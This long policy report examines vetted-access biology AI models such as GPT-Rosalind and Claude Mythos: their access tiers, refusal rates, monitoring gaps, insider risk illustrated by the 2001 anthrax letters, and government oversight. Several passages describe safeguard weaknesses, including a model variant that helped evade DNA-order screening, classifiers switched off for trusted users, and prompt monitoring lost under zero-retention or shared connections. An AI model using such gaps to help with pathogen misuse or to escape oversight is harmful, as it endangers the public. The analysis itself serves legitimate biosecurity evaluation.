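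The first version of GPT-Rosalind was only slightly better than OpenAI's general models. On BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, it got 75.1% of answers right at the first attempt, against 73.2% for GPT-5.4. It beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in another test, LABBench2, with the largest gain in designing DNA and enzymes for cloning experiments. Fewer refusals probably attracted biodefence teams more than these scores did.

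OpenAI did not explain why this model in particular needed restricting, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, which retells an article from *TIME*. A spokesperson said vetting let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, objected to companies making such decisions and compared it to letting them decide how much pollution may go into drinking water. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order, found it frustrating that chatbots refuse to discuss which mutations help the COVID virus spread, but thought they were right to refuse.

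On 29 May OpenAI opened the model to biodefence in two ways. Through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, it pays for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch tools for tasks such as modelling epidemics and detecting outbreaks early. Qualified teams worldwide can apply. OpenAI also created a route to the model for "select" US government and allied partners. It told R&D World that it had briefed the White House and several agencies and was moving to bring in public-health agencies, but its announcement named none of them as users.

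| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | First version, as a research preview | US business customers |
| 29 May | Rosalind Biodefense and the government route | Also developers of biodefence tools worldwide, and selected US and allied government bodies |
| 3 June | Version 5.5 | A wider set of trusted organisations |
| 11 September | End of the preview | Eligible organisations worldwide |
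| 30 October | Version 6 | Organisations approved for the less restricted of two access tiers |

### How a government body gets access

The government route is for work on biosecurity, biosafety, public-health preparedness and biodefence. OpenAI's examples are threat assessment and developing medical countermeasures. An agency that wanted the model for cancer research might not qualify, although a drug company can use it for that purpose.

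Every applicant must show that it has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, sound governance and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, specifies that the organisation needs a procedure for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and one named person who is accountable for safety. The organisation may give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and must withdraw it promptly when the need ends. The person who submits the form certifies that the answers are accurate and has their government-issued identity document checked.

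OpenAI applies two more checks to non-government applicants. It verifies the business and screens it for compliance problems, to keep out fraudulent applicants and those it could not hold to account. The difference is reasonable because a federal agency is easier to identify than a small biotechnology company. OpenAI has not explained which set of checks it applies to a national laboratory like Livermore, which DOE owns but a limited liability company runs. Livermore would have little trouble passing the extra checks, but they might matter for a little-known contractor that applies on an agency's behalf.

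OpenAI now sells two levels of access, Research and Discovery, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Research is for frontier biology and includes versions 5.5 and 6. Discovery is for everyday tasks such as reviewing literature and writing code, and uses version 5.5 with different safeguards and stricter monitoring. An organisation approved for Discovery must pass another review to move up to Research.

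In October, BioTender's *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026) reported that the Discovery model had first appeared on OpenAI's price list without explanation. It cost the same as Research, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, although Discovery customers had more restricted access. They also do not get version 6, even though OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) promised in September that all eligible organisations would get the latest Rosalind models as they came out.

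After approval, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms and the price, and then someone must give each approved user permission before they can use the model. In large organisations' accounts, version 6 starts with a two-week preview for administrators, during which it is off by default. A user may hold several roles, and a role that allows the model overrides one that does not, so an administrator who checks only one role could leave access open to someone who should not have it.

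OpenAI hosts GPT-Rosalind itself and does not offer it through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models. An agency that buys its other OpenAI models through Amazon would need a separate arrangement for this one. OpenAI has not announced a copy for a closed network like that of Venado at Los Alamos, so scientists at the NNSA laboratories presumably cannot use it on classified data. Hosting the model lets OpenAI watch for misuse to some extent and cut off a customer, neither of which it can easily do on that network.

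Approval covers only internal work by authorised staff, and customers may not offer outsiders the model through their own products or services. This seems to conflict with Rosalind Biodefense, whose developers are supposed to build tools for public-health teams and communities. The developers can use the model to write the software, but to put the model inside a tool that others use, they would seem to need an exemption, or their users would need their own approvals.

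### The work planned at Livermore and Johns Hopkins

OpenAI announced two early-stage laboratory projects along with the government route. Livermore was "examining" how the model could help its scientists design medical countermeasures. In that work, researchers use each round of simulations and laboratory tests to choose the next candidates. A language model could help most between rounds, by comparing new results with published studies and suggesting why a candidate failed.

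The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university research centre that works mainly for the US government, planned to connect GPT-Rosalind to its protein-engineering platform to screen mutant enzymes faster. An enzyme has far more possible mutations than anyone can test, so a model that picks promising ones saves laboratory time. The laboratory wanted to use the platform to develop treatments and countermeasures and to characterise emerging biological threats. A public model is most likely to refuse to help with the last of these, because that work can involve asking what a mutation allows a pathogen or toxin to do.

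OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccines. CEPI wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new epidemic threat. OpenAI linked this aim to an Ebola outbreak under way in May.

No results from this work were public by late November 2026. Six months is a short time in countermeasure research, and some results may never be published. The case for the model's value to government biologists still rests on OpenAI's own tests and on what its partners hope to do. The Applied Physics Laboratory could show whether the special access was worthwhile by reporting how many mutants its scientists had to test before finding a good one, with GPT-Rosalind and with a public model.

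### Version 5.5: few refusals and no real-time blocking

OpenAI made version 5.5 of GPT-Rosalind by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, on life-sciences data. It scored 63.2% on a test about the effects of changing a step in a real laboratory procedure, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gain on a medicinal chemistry test was only 2.4 percentage points. On LifeSciBench, a set of research tasks judged by outside experts, OpenAI ranked GPT-Rosalind above GPT-5.5 and models from Google and xAI. *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) pointed out that the ranking left out Anthropic's models. The ranking is therefore of little help to an agency choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic.

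The model's behaviour changed more. OpenAI trained version 5.5 "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", except malicious requests for help with weapons. Malicious requests have to be identified from little more than the user's own words. The model will probably refuse to help someone who announces a plan to hurt people, but it is harder to stop someone who describes the same work as vaccine research, which at a biodefence laboratory would usually be a true description.

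Version 5.5 has no real-time blocking. OpenAI still runs classifiers, but uses their results as one signal for later review, together with signs of trouble in an account or organisation and information from the customer. Specialists review high-risk activity where possible. OpenAI also tries to notice when a customer changes its purpose or group of users, or stops maintaining its access controls. It may then ask for an explanation, require fixes, or restrict or revoke access.

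| | GPT-6 Astra (public) | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | General public and ordinary business customers | Staff of approved organisations | Staff of approved organisations in the Research tier |
| Refusals on OpenAI's biorisk questions | 29.2% | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| Real-time blocking | Yes | No | Not announced |
| Customer's duties | Ordinary usage rules | Limit access, train users, guard against insiders | The same, and have a qualified person review results before acting on them |
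| Main response to misuse | Block the answer; suspend the account | Investigate; restrict or revoke access | Restrict or revoke access |

Removing the blocking makes sense for the intended users. A classifier that stops suspicious answers would often interrupt people whose job is to study dangerous pathogens, and they would have to appeal or reword their question each time. Without blocking, however, OpenAI can act only after the user has the answer. It can then revoke access to prevent further questions, but the user keeps everything the model has already produced.

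Version 5.5 was not exceptionally knowledgeable about weapons. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology or on creating threats, and it did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of virology troubleshooting. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses about ten times as much computing power per answer, to outperform it on some of the risk tests. In one design task, version 5.5 had to write DNA sequences that would attract 11 proteins that switch genes on and off. OpenAI's threshold for concern was beating a simple, freely available program 80% of the time, and version 5.5 fell well short. OpenAI therefore restricted this version mostly because of its willingness to answer.

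### Version 6: the public model with a different refusal boundary

Infobae reports that OpenAI made version 6 without extra training. Version 5.5 was trained separately, but version 6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the public flagship at the time. It differs from Astra in what it will answer and who may use it. OpenAI also calls it GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

Version 6 did much better than version 5.5 on three tests of useful work:

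| Test | Version 5.5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Analysis of genomic data, one attempt | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks contributed by working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, using the largest reasoning budget it tried. The genomics test also used a different set-up from the one customers get, so a laboratory should not expect to match these figures. Because the weights are shared, the gains come from progress in OpenAI's general models. A biologist whose questions GPT-6 Astra does not refuse might get most of these gains from the public product.

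OpenAI has not fully explained how one set of weights can have two refusal boundaries, but it has described a mechanism that could allow this. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra with a setting it can use to make the model refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. GPT-Rosalind-6 may use a similar setting to refuse a narrower range. If so, OpenAI could tighten the boundary for a single customer without retraining the model. But anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model's weights.

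Version 6 may have real-time blocking, although version 5.5 had none. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has a section on "model behavior and system safeguards", whereas the earlier system card discussed "model-level boundaries". System safeguards could include both monitoring and classifiers that block answers.

SecureBio's outside tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the boundary matters. Version 6 of GPT-Rosalind shares GPT-6 Astra's weights, so the results apply to its knowledge but not to its refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% on a virology troubleshooting test, excluding questions it refused, compared with 21.6% for human experts. A variant without any biology safeguards scored 72.8% on a task that involves evading the screening of DNA orders. When only the classifiers were switched off, GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals still stopped every such request.

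SecureBio also said that a failure of those refusals would matter more for vetted customers, because a developer may switch off its classifiers for trusted access, leaving only the model's training to stop a dangerous answer. The faulty early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests on the same task. If the fault had survived into a later Rosalind model without real-time blocking, nothing would have stopped the model from answering the requests it failed to refuse. SecureBio's published results do not cover any version of GPT-Rosalind, and nobody outside OpenAI has reported whether version 6, with its looser boundary, still refuses such requests.

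### One risk test, step by step

OpenAI's biorisk knowledge test shows how moving the boundary changes a model's measured abilities. OpenAI asks the model each multiple-choice question 32 times and takes the most frequent answer.

GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the time and got 63.3% of the questions right, while Version 6 refused 9.4% of the time and got 78.3% right. The two have the same weights, so the 15-point difference almost certainly comes from GPT-6 Astra refusing questions it could have answered correctly. The extra answers would help both a vaccine team and an attacker with an approved account.

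Refusals can hide how dangerous a model could be, because a refused question normally counts as wrong even though a jailbreak might bring out the answer. OpenAI therefore calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct. Version 6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability, the level at which it requires stronger safeguards.

Adding the 9.4% of refusals to the 78.3% of correct answers would give 87.7%, which is more than the reported score. The likeliest explanation is that the refusal rate counts single attempts, while the score counts questions. Three invented questions show the effect:

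| Results of 32 attempts | Correct if refusals count as wrong? | Correct if refusals count as right? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 right, 8 refused, 4 wrong | Yes | Yes |
| 8 right, 20 refused, 4 wrong | No | Yes |
| 4 right, 8 refused, 20 wrong | No | No |

The model refused 36 of these 96 attempts (37.5%). Its score rises by 33.3 points, from one question in three to two in three. The eight refusals in the first row don't change the score because the model already had that question right, and the eight in the last row are too few to outweigh its wrong answers. Similarly, version 6 could gain 6.7 points from a refusal rate of 9.4%.

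The two scores give a range for what the model knows. The lower score assumes the model could not have answered any of the questions it mostly refused, and the higher score assumes it could have answered all of them. The 80% line falls between the two, so version 6 crosses it on this test only with the adjustment. The higher score's assumption is cautious, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. With the adjustment, version 6 passed the High threshold on three of four evaluations. OpenAI kept it at High, which was likely anyway because GPT-6 Astra already had that rating.

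None of this measures what a person could do with the answers. Active Site's trial measured that for novices, but nobody has published a comparable trial with trained scientists like those who use GPT-Rosalind.

Version 5.5 refused 1.8% of these questions, about a fifth of the rate for version 6. A biodefence team that moves to version 6 gets better analysis but will probably have more of its most sensitive questions refused. OpenAI lets Research customers keep version 5.5 for existing work, and some teams may want to use both.

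### The insider problem

OpenAI's approach relies on approved institutions to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Institutions have advantages over anonymous accounts because they know who their staff are, many have committees that review dangerous experiments, and an employee who misuses the model can lose a career or go to prison. But the 2001 anthrax letters, the best-known biological attack in the United States, may have come from inside an institution that would easily meet OpenAI's requirements.

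In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had been there for about two decades and had helped the FBI examine material from one of the letters. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and maintained that he had acted alone.

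Part of the evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters contained several unusual mutations. The FBI looked for the same mutations in more than 1,000 laboratory samples of the strain and traced the matches to a flask that Ivins kept. It also relied on his emails and on door records showing him working alone in the laboratory late at night before the letters were posted.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its methods. In 2011 the council's committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories use in vaccine research. It found that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture. It concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came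 from. The committee did not review the rest of the case or judge whether Ivins was guilty.

The doubts concern which flask the spores came from, and therefore who could have taken them, so the case is better evidence of a risk from laboratories than of Ivins's guilt. The letters contained a known laboratory strain, so the spores very probably descended from the stock of a laboratory that was supposed to control it. It is reasonable to consider the possibility of an insider when deciding who should get a model like GPT-Rosalind, without treating the FBI's conclusion as proven.

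The comparison with AI has limits, because someone who has grown anthrax for 20 years needs little help from a model to grow more. A model could do more for an employee who has access to a pathogen through their job but lacks the skills to misuse it, or for an expert who turns to an unfamiliar organism. Many employees of a biodefence laboratory already have equipment and materials that an outsider would struggle to get, so any skill they gain from a model could matter more than it would for an outsider.

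Withholding the model, however, would not remove the danger. An insider would still have the pathogens, the scientific literature and expert colleagues to ask, while the laboratory's vaccine work would lose a useful tool. An insider who uses GPT-Rosalind may also leave a record. In 2001 investigators had to reconstruct a suspect's behaviour from door records and emails, and prompts would reveal much more about what someone was trying to do. The strength of the case for trusted access depends largely on whether anyone reads those prompts in time.

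### What OpenAI's controls would catch

The review of the organisation would not stop an experienced anthrax researcher with harmful plans at an Army institute that develops vaccines, because the government route exists for that kind of applicant. The researcher would also pass the test for individual access, which is a legitimate need for the model. The model should refuse an openly malicious request, but the researcher would have no reason to make one. Their questions about anthrax would match the approved purpose, so a classifier that flagged those questions would also flag their colleagues' questions.

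That leaves the customer's own controls on insiders, which OpenAI requires but does not describe in much detail. Strong controls might include having a second scientist look at unusual prompts or suspending access when a colleague raises a concern, while weak ones might amount to an annual training course. OpenAI has not announced that it inspects these controls or said what minimum it would accept. Fort Detrick had controls in 2001. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed Ivins's medical records on the assumption that he was guilty. It concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance and that the information had been available.

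Version 6 requires a qualified person to review the model's results before they inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision. This is a sensible protection against mistakes like the wrong DNA sequences that misled novices in 2025. It does little against someone acting in bad faith, who would skip the review.

OpenAI's own monitoring is independent of a suspect's friends and managers, but how much it covers depends on the contract. Applicants can ask about data handling, and OpenAI has an option called Zero Data Retention, under which it does not keep the customer's prompts. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not switch that option on automatically. A government body with sensitive research would have good reasons to ask for it, but OpenAI would then have no prompts for specialists to review later. A slow change in one person's questions could go unnoticed unless the agency stored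 its own records and let someone outside the project read them.

Small groups have a different weakness, which is that the person who controls access may be the one who misuses the model. Under a separate plan for US university laboratories, that person is the head of the laboratory or a designated lead, so the control works if a student misuses the model but not if the head does. A government programme run by one senior scientist could have the same problem if that scientist were also accountable to OpenAI for safety. An agency could avoid this by making someone outside the research team accountable, though OpenAI's published requirements do not demand it.

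Software that uses the model can also hide individual users' identities from OpenAI. OpenAI allows separately approved organisations to build GPT-Rosalind into their internal tools, as the Applied Physics Laboratory plans to do with its protein platform. If everyone's requests reach OpenAI through one shared connection, they may appear to come from a single customer. Only the laboratory could then tell which employee sent each request, and only if its engineers had designed the platform to record it.

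OpenAI has not published how many organisations have applied for GPT-Rosalind, how many it has turned down, or whether it has ever revoked access. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strictly it applies its rules or how often its monitoring finds anything. Anthropic's counterpart, which opened in the autumn, also depends on the vetting of institutions.

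## Autumn 2026: access programmes that governments help to design

OpenAI decides who may use GPT-Rosalind, but governments took part in two comparable arrangements in autumn 2026. The US government helped Anthropic set up a biology programme for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, and the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply with models. It is still unclear how much say either government has over which questions the models will answer.

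### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. They are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, but only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos 5.1.

If a Fable 5.1 user asks about life sciences research and development, automated safeguards send the question to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which are less capable in biology, so the user may get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic has adjusted these safeguards so that they interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often than at Fable 5's launch. This helps students and patients more than government biologists, who mostly ask about research.

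The Life Sciences Verification Programme gives professionals a way past the restriction. It offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards "designed for professional research and development activities" and keeps all other safeguards in place, including those for cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement did not list the requests that the programme permits. IntuitionLabs, a vendor of AI services, quotes the model's system card as restricting "dual-use research biology capabilities" for ordinary users, a description that would cover much biodefence work.

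Many drugs work by binding to a target. Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design binding proteins for 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory. Nearly half of the designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. At those rates, a countermeasures team that wants five working proteins would need to make about 10 designs instead of 33 to 50.

Anthropic reported that its designs for three of the targets bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public competitions. One was a protein from Nipah, a deadly virus. But Anthropic compared its Nipah designs only with entries aimed at the same part of the protein. A competitor's design for another part was about as good as Claude's best.

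By mid-November, vetted users had access to a newer version, Mythos 5.2. It scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general model Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. On this test, at least, a vetted user gains more from the looser safeguards than from the stronger model. On a test of general scientific work, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public safeguards reduced performance very little there.

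### What the US government is known to have done

Anthropic wrote that it had developed the biology programme "in partnership with the US government" and had enrolled the first participants in the same way. R&D World described the programme as open by invitation to selected US organisations. Anthropic did not say that the government co-wrote the terms, nor did it name the department involved. Officials may have drafted conditions, suggested participants, or only approved what Anthropic proposed. The government's exact role cannot be confirmed without an official US account.

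Events in June suggest that the government had real influence, whoever wrote the biology terms. After its export order forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to have the model back. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), which cites Semafor. In September Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on offering Mythos 5.1 to more organisations at home and abroad.

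Anthropic has been more specific about its cybersecurity programme. It and the US government jointly review each applicant for the least restricted of the programme's three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). For biology, Anthropic has described government involvement only in enrolling the first participants. By mid-November, life scientists could apply for themselves, and Anthropic may be judging those applications alone.

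The company also measured the effect of each cybersecurity tier by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users, 46 in the most restricted tier and none in the middle tier. Similar figures for biology would help a laboratory judge whether the programme is worth joining.

It is not known whether any national laboratory takes part. Anthropic described the first users of Mythos 5.1 only as "a set of US organizations", which may or may not include Livermore, already a Claude licensee. On 30 November the company put Mythos 5.2 into a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government, but it offers the model there to security teams for cyber defence (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026). A government biologist would presumably still have to apply to the life-sciences programme and ask whether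 its terms cover that cloud.

Data storage could put some laboratories off. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts for 30 days to check for misuse. It is introducing an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts on cloud systems the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. The customer's own staff normally review any suspicious exchange that needs a human check. A laboratory could then keep unpublished virus research to itself, but its staff would be investigating their own colleagues. Until the system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can use Mythos 5.2 without data retention, but Anthropic has announced no such exception for life scientists.

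### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab in late October 2026. The fullest description appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* and is apparently the government's own text. The lab will be an independent non-profit with enough autonomy to move as fast as a company. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw the lab as part of a pattern of the government setting up AI bodies outside its existing departments.

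Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes two objectives for the lab: to speed up research, and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's narrower plan for the first phase is to detect new threats earlier and develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. The lab's wider mission includes preventing biological threats, some of which AI may make possible. But the government has not announced that the lab will test frontier models for dangerous abilities or decide which questions the models should answer.

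The promised support comes in very different forms:

| Supporter | Amount | What it has promised |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits; trusted access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, trusted access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None announced | Joint research; it "will look to" provide access to Gemini and its science models |
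| Basecamp Research, a British AI biology company | None announced | Its biology models and expertise |

The public money is part of a £165 million biosecurity initiative that also includes £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* describes the lab's share as "earmarked", and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the government "plans to establish" the lab. Neither article reports any spending or research. Google DeepMind had already launched its own programme on biological threats in July and claimed more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

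The company contributions are hard to compare with the government's £100 million because credits cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment, and they probably cost the companies less than their face value. At the listed price of Mythos 5.2, £100 million would buy about 3.3 trillion tokens of output, or 33 billion for each of 100 scientists. A small laboratory might never use that much, even with AI agents running all day. Because Anthropic's contribution is stated as "up to" the headline figure, the actual amount could be far smaller.

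OpenAI will provide access through its existing biodefence programme, so it will presumably vet users itself and decide which requests the model refuses. The published terms for GPT-Rosalind restrict it to the approved organisation's staff. The British lab is supposed to work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the government's defence laboratory, Dstl. Scientists at those agencies may need separate approval to use a tool the lab has built on the model.

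Access to Mythos could be more complicated, because in September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations and was discussing foreign partners with the US government. If that is still the case, the lab will need agreement from both Anthropic and the US government. Another US order like the one in June could also interrupt a British public-interest body's work during an outbreak.

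A scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry, and charities and similar bodies will support the lab. The government has promised further details but has not yet said whether the committee can overrule the lab's managers, or whether "industry" includes the companies that supply the models.

### How the decisions are divided

| | Mythos biology programme | AI Biosecurity Lab |
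|---|---|---|
| Who sets the purpose of the work | The approved organisation, within Anthropic's terms | The UK government sets the mission; the lab presumably chooses projects |
| Who selects users | Anthropic, with the US government for at least the first participants | Presumably the lab, subject to the suppliers' vetting |
| Who decides what the model answers | Anthropic; the government's influence is unknown | Presumably each supplier |
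| Who can stop access | Anthropic; the US government has forced it to do so before | The suppliers; possibly the US government |
| State in late 2026 | First participants enrolled, applications open | Announced, with no research reported |

As far as is known, neither arrangement lets a ministry decide which requests the models refuse. The US government appears to have more influence over who gets Mythos than the British government will have over the models in its lab. Britain could still negotiate better terms, since the lab's contracts with its suppliers are not public.

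### Should a public body decide?

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that the company had blocked this work voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed. Her point also applies to trusted access, because a company that sets its own rules can relax them when it needs customers, and a scientist it turns away may have nowhere to appeal. A public body can be required to publish its criteria and defend its decisions in court.

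Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. It has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and intends to run drug programmes, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, but a biotechnology company that applies for Mythos may still have to describe its plans to a future competitor. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-sciences work, said the company was "always balancing" faster progress on medicines against the risks, which addresses safety but not the conflict of interest.

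Governments also have information and powers that a model developer lacks. The research organisation RAND recommends several layers of protection against AI-assisted weapons: restricting access, screening the materials someone would need, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks, according to Hindustan Times. A developer can restrict its model and watch for misuse, but it cannot easily find out whether an applicant is under investigation or has been refused a permit to handle a pathogen.

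The strongest reason for caution about public control is that health agencies lost access to Claude in February because of a dispute unrelated to their work. A government that decides who may use a biology model could put similar pressure on a university or a foreign laboratory. Officials also know less than the developer about how a new model fails. It might work better if a public body set the criteria and heard appeals while the developer handled applications and watched for misuse. Anthropic's partnership with the US government may already work roughly like this, but outsiders cannot tell.

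### Evaluators that depend on developers

An organisation that assesses AI companies may hesitate to criticise them if it relies on them for money or models. If the AI Biosecurity Lab receives everything it has been promised, two-thirds of its £300 million will come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose its scientists found that a supplier's model gave dangerous help to anyone who claimed to be designing a vaccine. Publishing the finding would embarrass the supplier, which might then restrict the model that the lab used every day. The scientists would have a reason to keep quiet even if nobody at the company asked them to.

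This objection is less serious because the AI Security Institute, not the lab, is Britain's official tester of frontier models. The institute received another £120 million of public money in the same announcement. The lab also has two competing suppliers and may gain a third in Google, so it could continue if one of them withdrew.

But the lab will have some influence over regulation. The government wants it to work with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and to "inform the regulation of AI-designed medicines". Anthropic plans to develop medicines with AI, so it would be supplying a body that helps to shape the rules for its own future products. This conflict seems more immediate than any over model testing.

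Public funding does not make an evaluator fully independent either, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model or switch off its safeguards for a test. An evaluator that depends on a developer can still publish unfavourable findings. SecureBio relied on OpenAI for early variants of GPT-6.2 Astra and reported that one of them rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. But OpenAI had supplied a corrected variant by then, and an evaluator would find it harder to publish a fault that the developer had declined to fix.

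People also move between the two sides. Matt Clifford, who praised the new lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as Reid notes. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led a study of whether chatbots help novices with biology, joined OpenAI in June. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field, and governments benefit when experts leave companies to join them. But they are still a reason to require evaluators to disclose job talks with the companies they evaluate.

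Refusing all help from developers could leave the public with less information. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but its announcement mentioned no outside check of its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next biological risk tier. An evaluator that used free credits to check that conclusion would be better than none, provided it could publish its findings.

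Clifford's statement about the lab described its benefits but did not address its independence. So far, the government has addressed independence through the lab's design, which includes a separate legal body, public money, an advisory committee and, it hopes, philanthropic funding. It could also require the companies to commit their credits for a fixed period, whatever the lab publishes about their models.

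## Who oversees these deployments: the rules from 2023 to late 2026

The US government relies on negotiation to influence who may use Mythos, because no federal law regulates what information an AI model may give a biologist. Two sets of rules are relevant. Since 2023, presidents and the White House budget office have issued orders on how agencies test, buy and use AI, but most of these hardly mention biology. Much older rules govern work with dangerous organisms, whether or not anyone used a model to plan it. The government rewrote large parts of both sets between 2023 and 2026, and some of the replacements were probably still incomplete in late November 2026.

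### The 2023 order and the 2024 memorandum

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed biological risk more fully than Trump's main orders on AI have. It directed DOE to develop ways of testing whether AI models could help create biological, chemical or nuclear threats. It also required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

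Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as defunct. The reporting duty ended, but agencies and laboratories could choose to continue testing. Los Alamos published its bench study eleven months after the revocation.

Biden had also signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, the main contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. It also called for a plan for classified tests of whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. A companion framework banned some uses of AI in national security systems and required agencies to assess the risks of others. These systems are government computers that hold classified information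 or directly support military and intelligence work. Venado, on its classified network, is presumably one.

It is unclear whether the memorandum is still in effect. Trump did not revoke it along with the 2023 order, but he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to withdraw. If this one has lapsed, DOE's internal rules may be the only ones governing the use of AI on Venado.

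### How agencies may use and buy AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 covers the use of AI. Most of its requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, in which a model's output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a use before it begins, assess its likely effects, monitor it and keep a trained person in charge. OMB presumes that some purposes are high-impact, including the design and use of hazardous biological agents, but an agency can decide that a particular case is not high-impact.

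M-25-22, which covers purchases, directs agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. The advice against depending on one supplier proved useful within a year, when Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude.

Both memoranda exclude national security systems. They cover a CDC scientist who uses a model in an ordinary government cloud, but not a weapons laboratory that runs the same model on a classified network. The 2024 framework was supposed to cover those excluded systems, so its uncertain status matters most for work on the most sensitive biology.

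OMB also wrote the memoranda for agencies, so the company that runs Livermore has to follow them only as far as DOE passes the requirements on, usually through the laboratory's contract. Even where they apply, they may not cover a biologist who asks a chatbot for ideas and then decides for herself, because the model's answer would not be the principal basis for her decision.

### Voluntary testing

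CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. In August 2024, under its old name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their major new models before and after release. That November it set up a task force on national security testing whose members included ten DOE laboratories, so some of the institutions that use these models also help evaluate them. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

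The agreements are voluntary. CAISI can measure how much information about viruses a model can provide and tell the developer about weak safeguards, but it cannot stop a release. It also has no duty to check what a laboratory does with the model afterwards.

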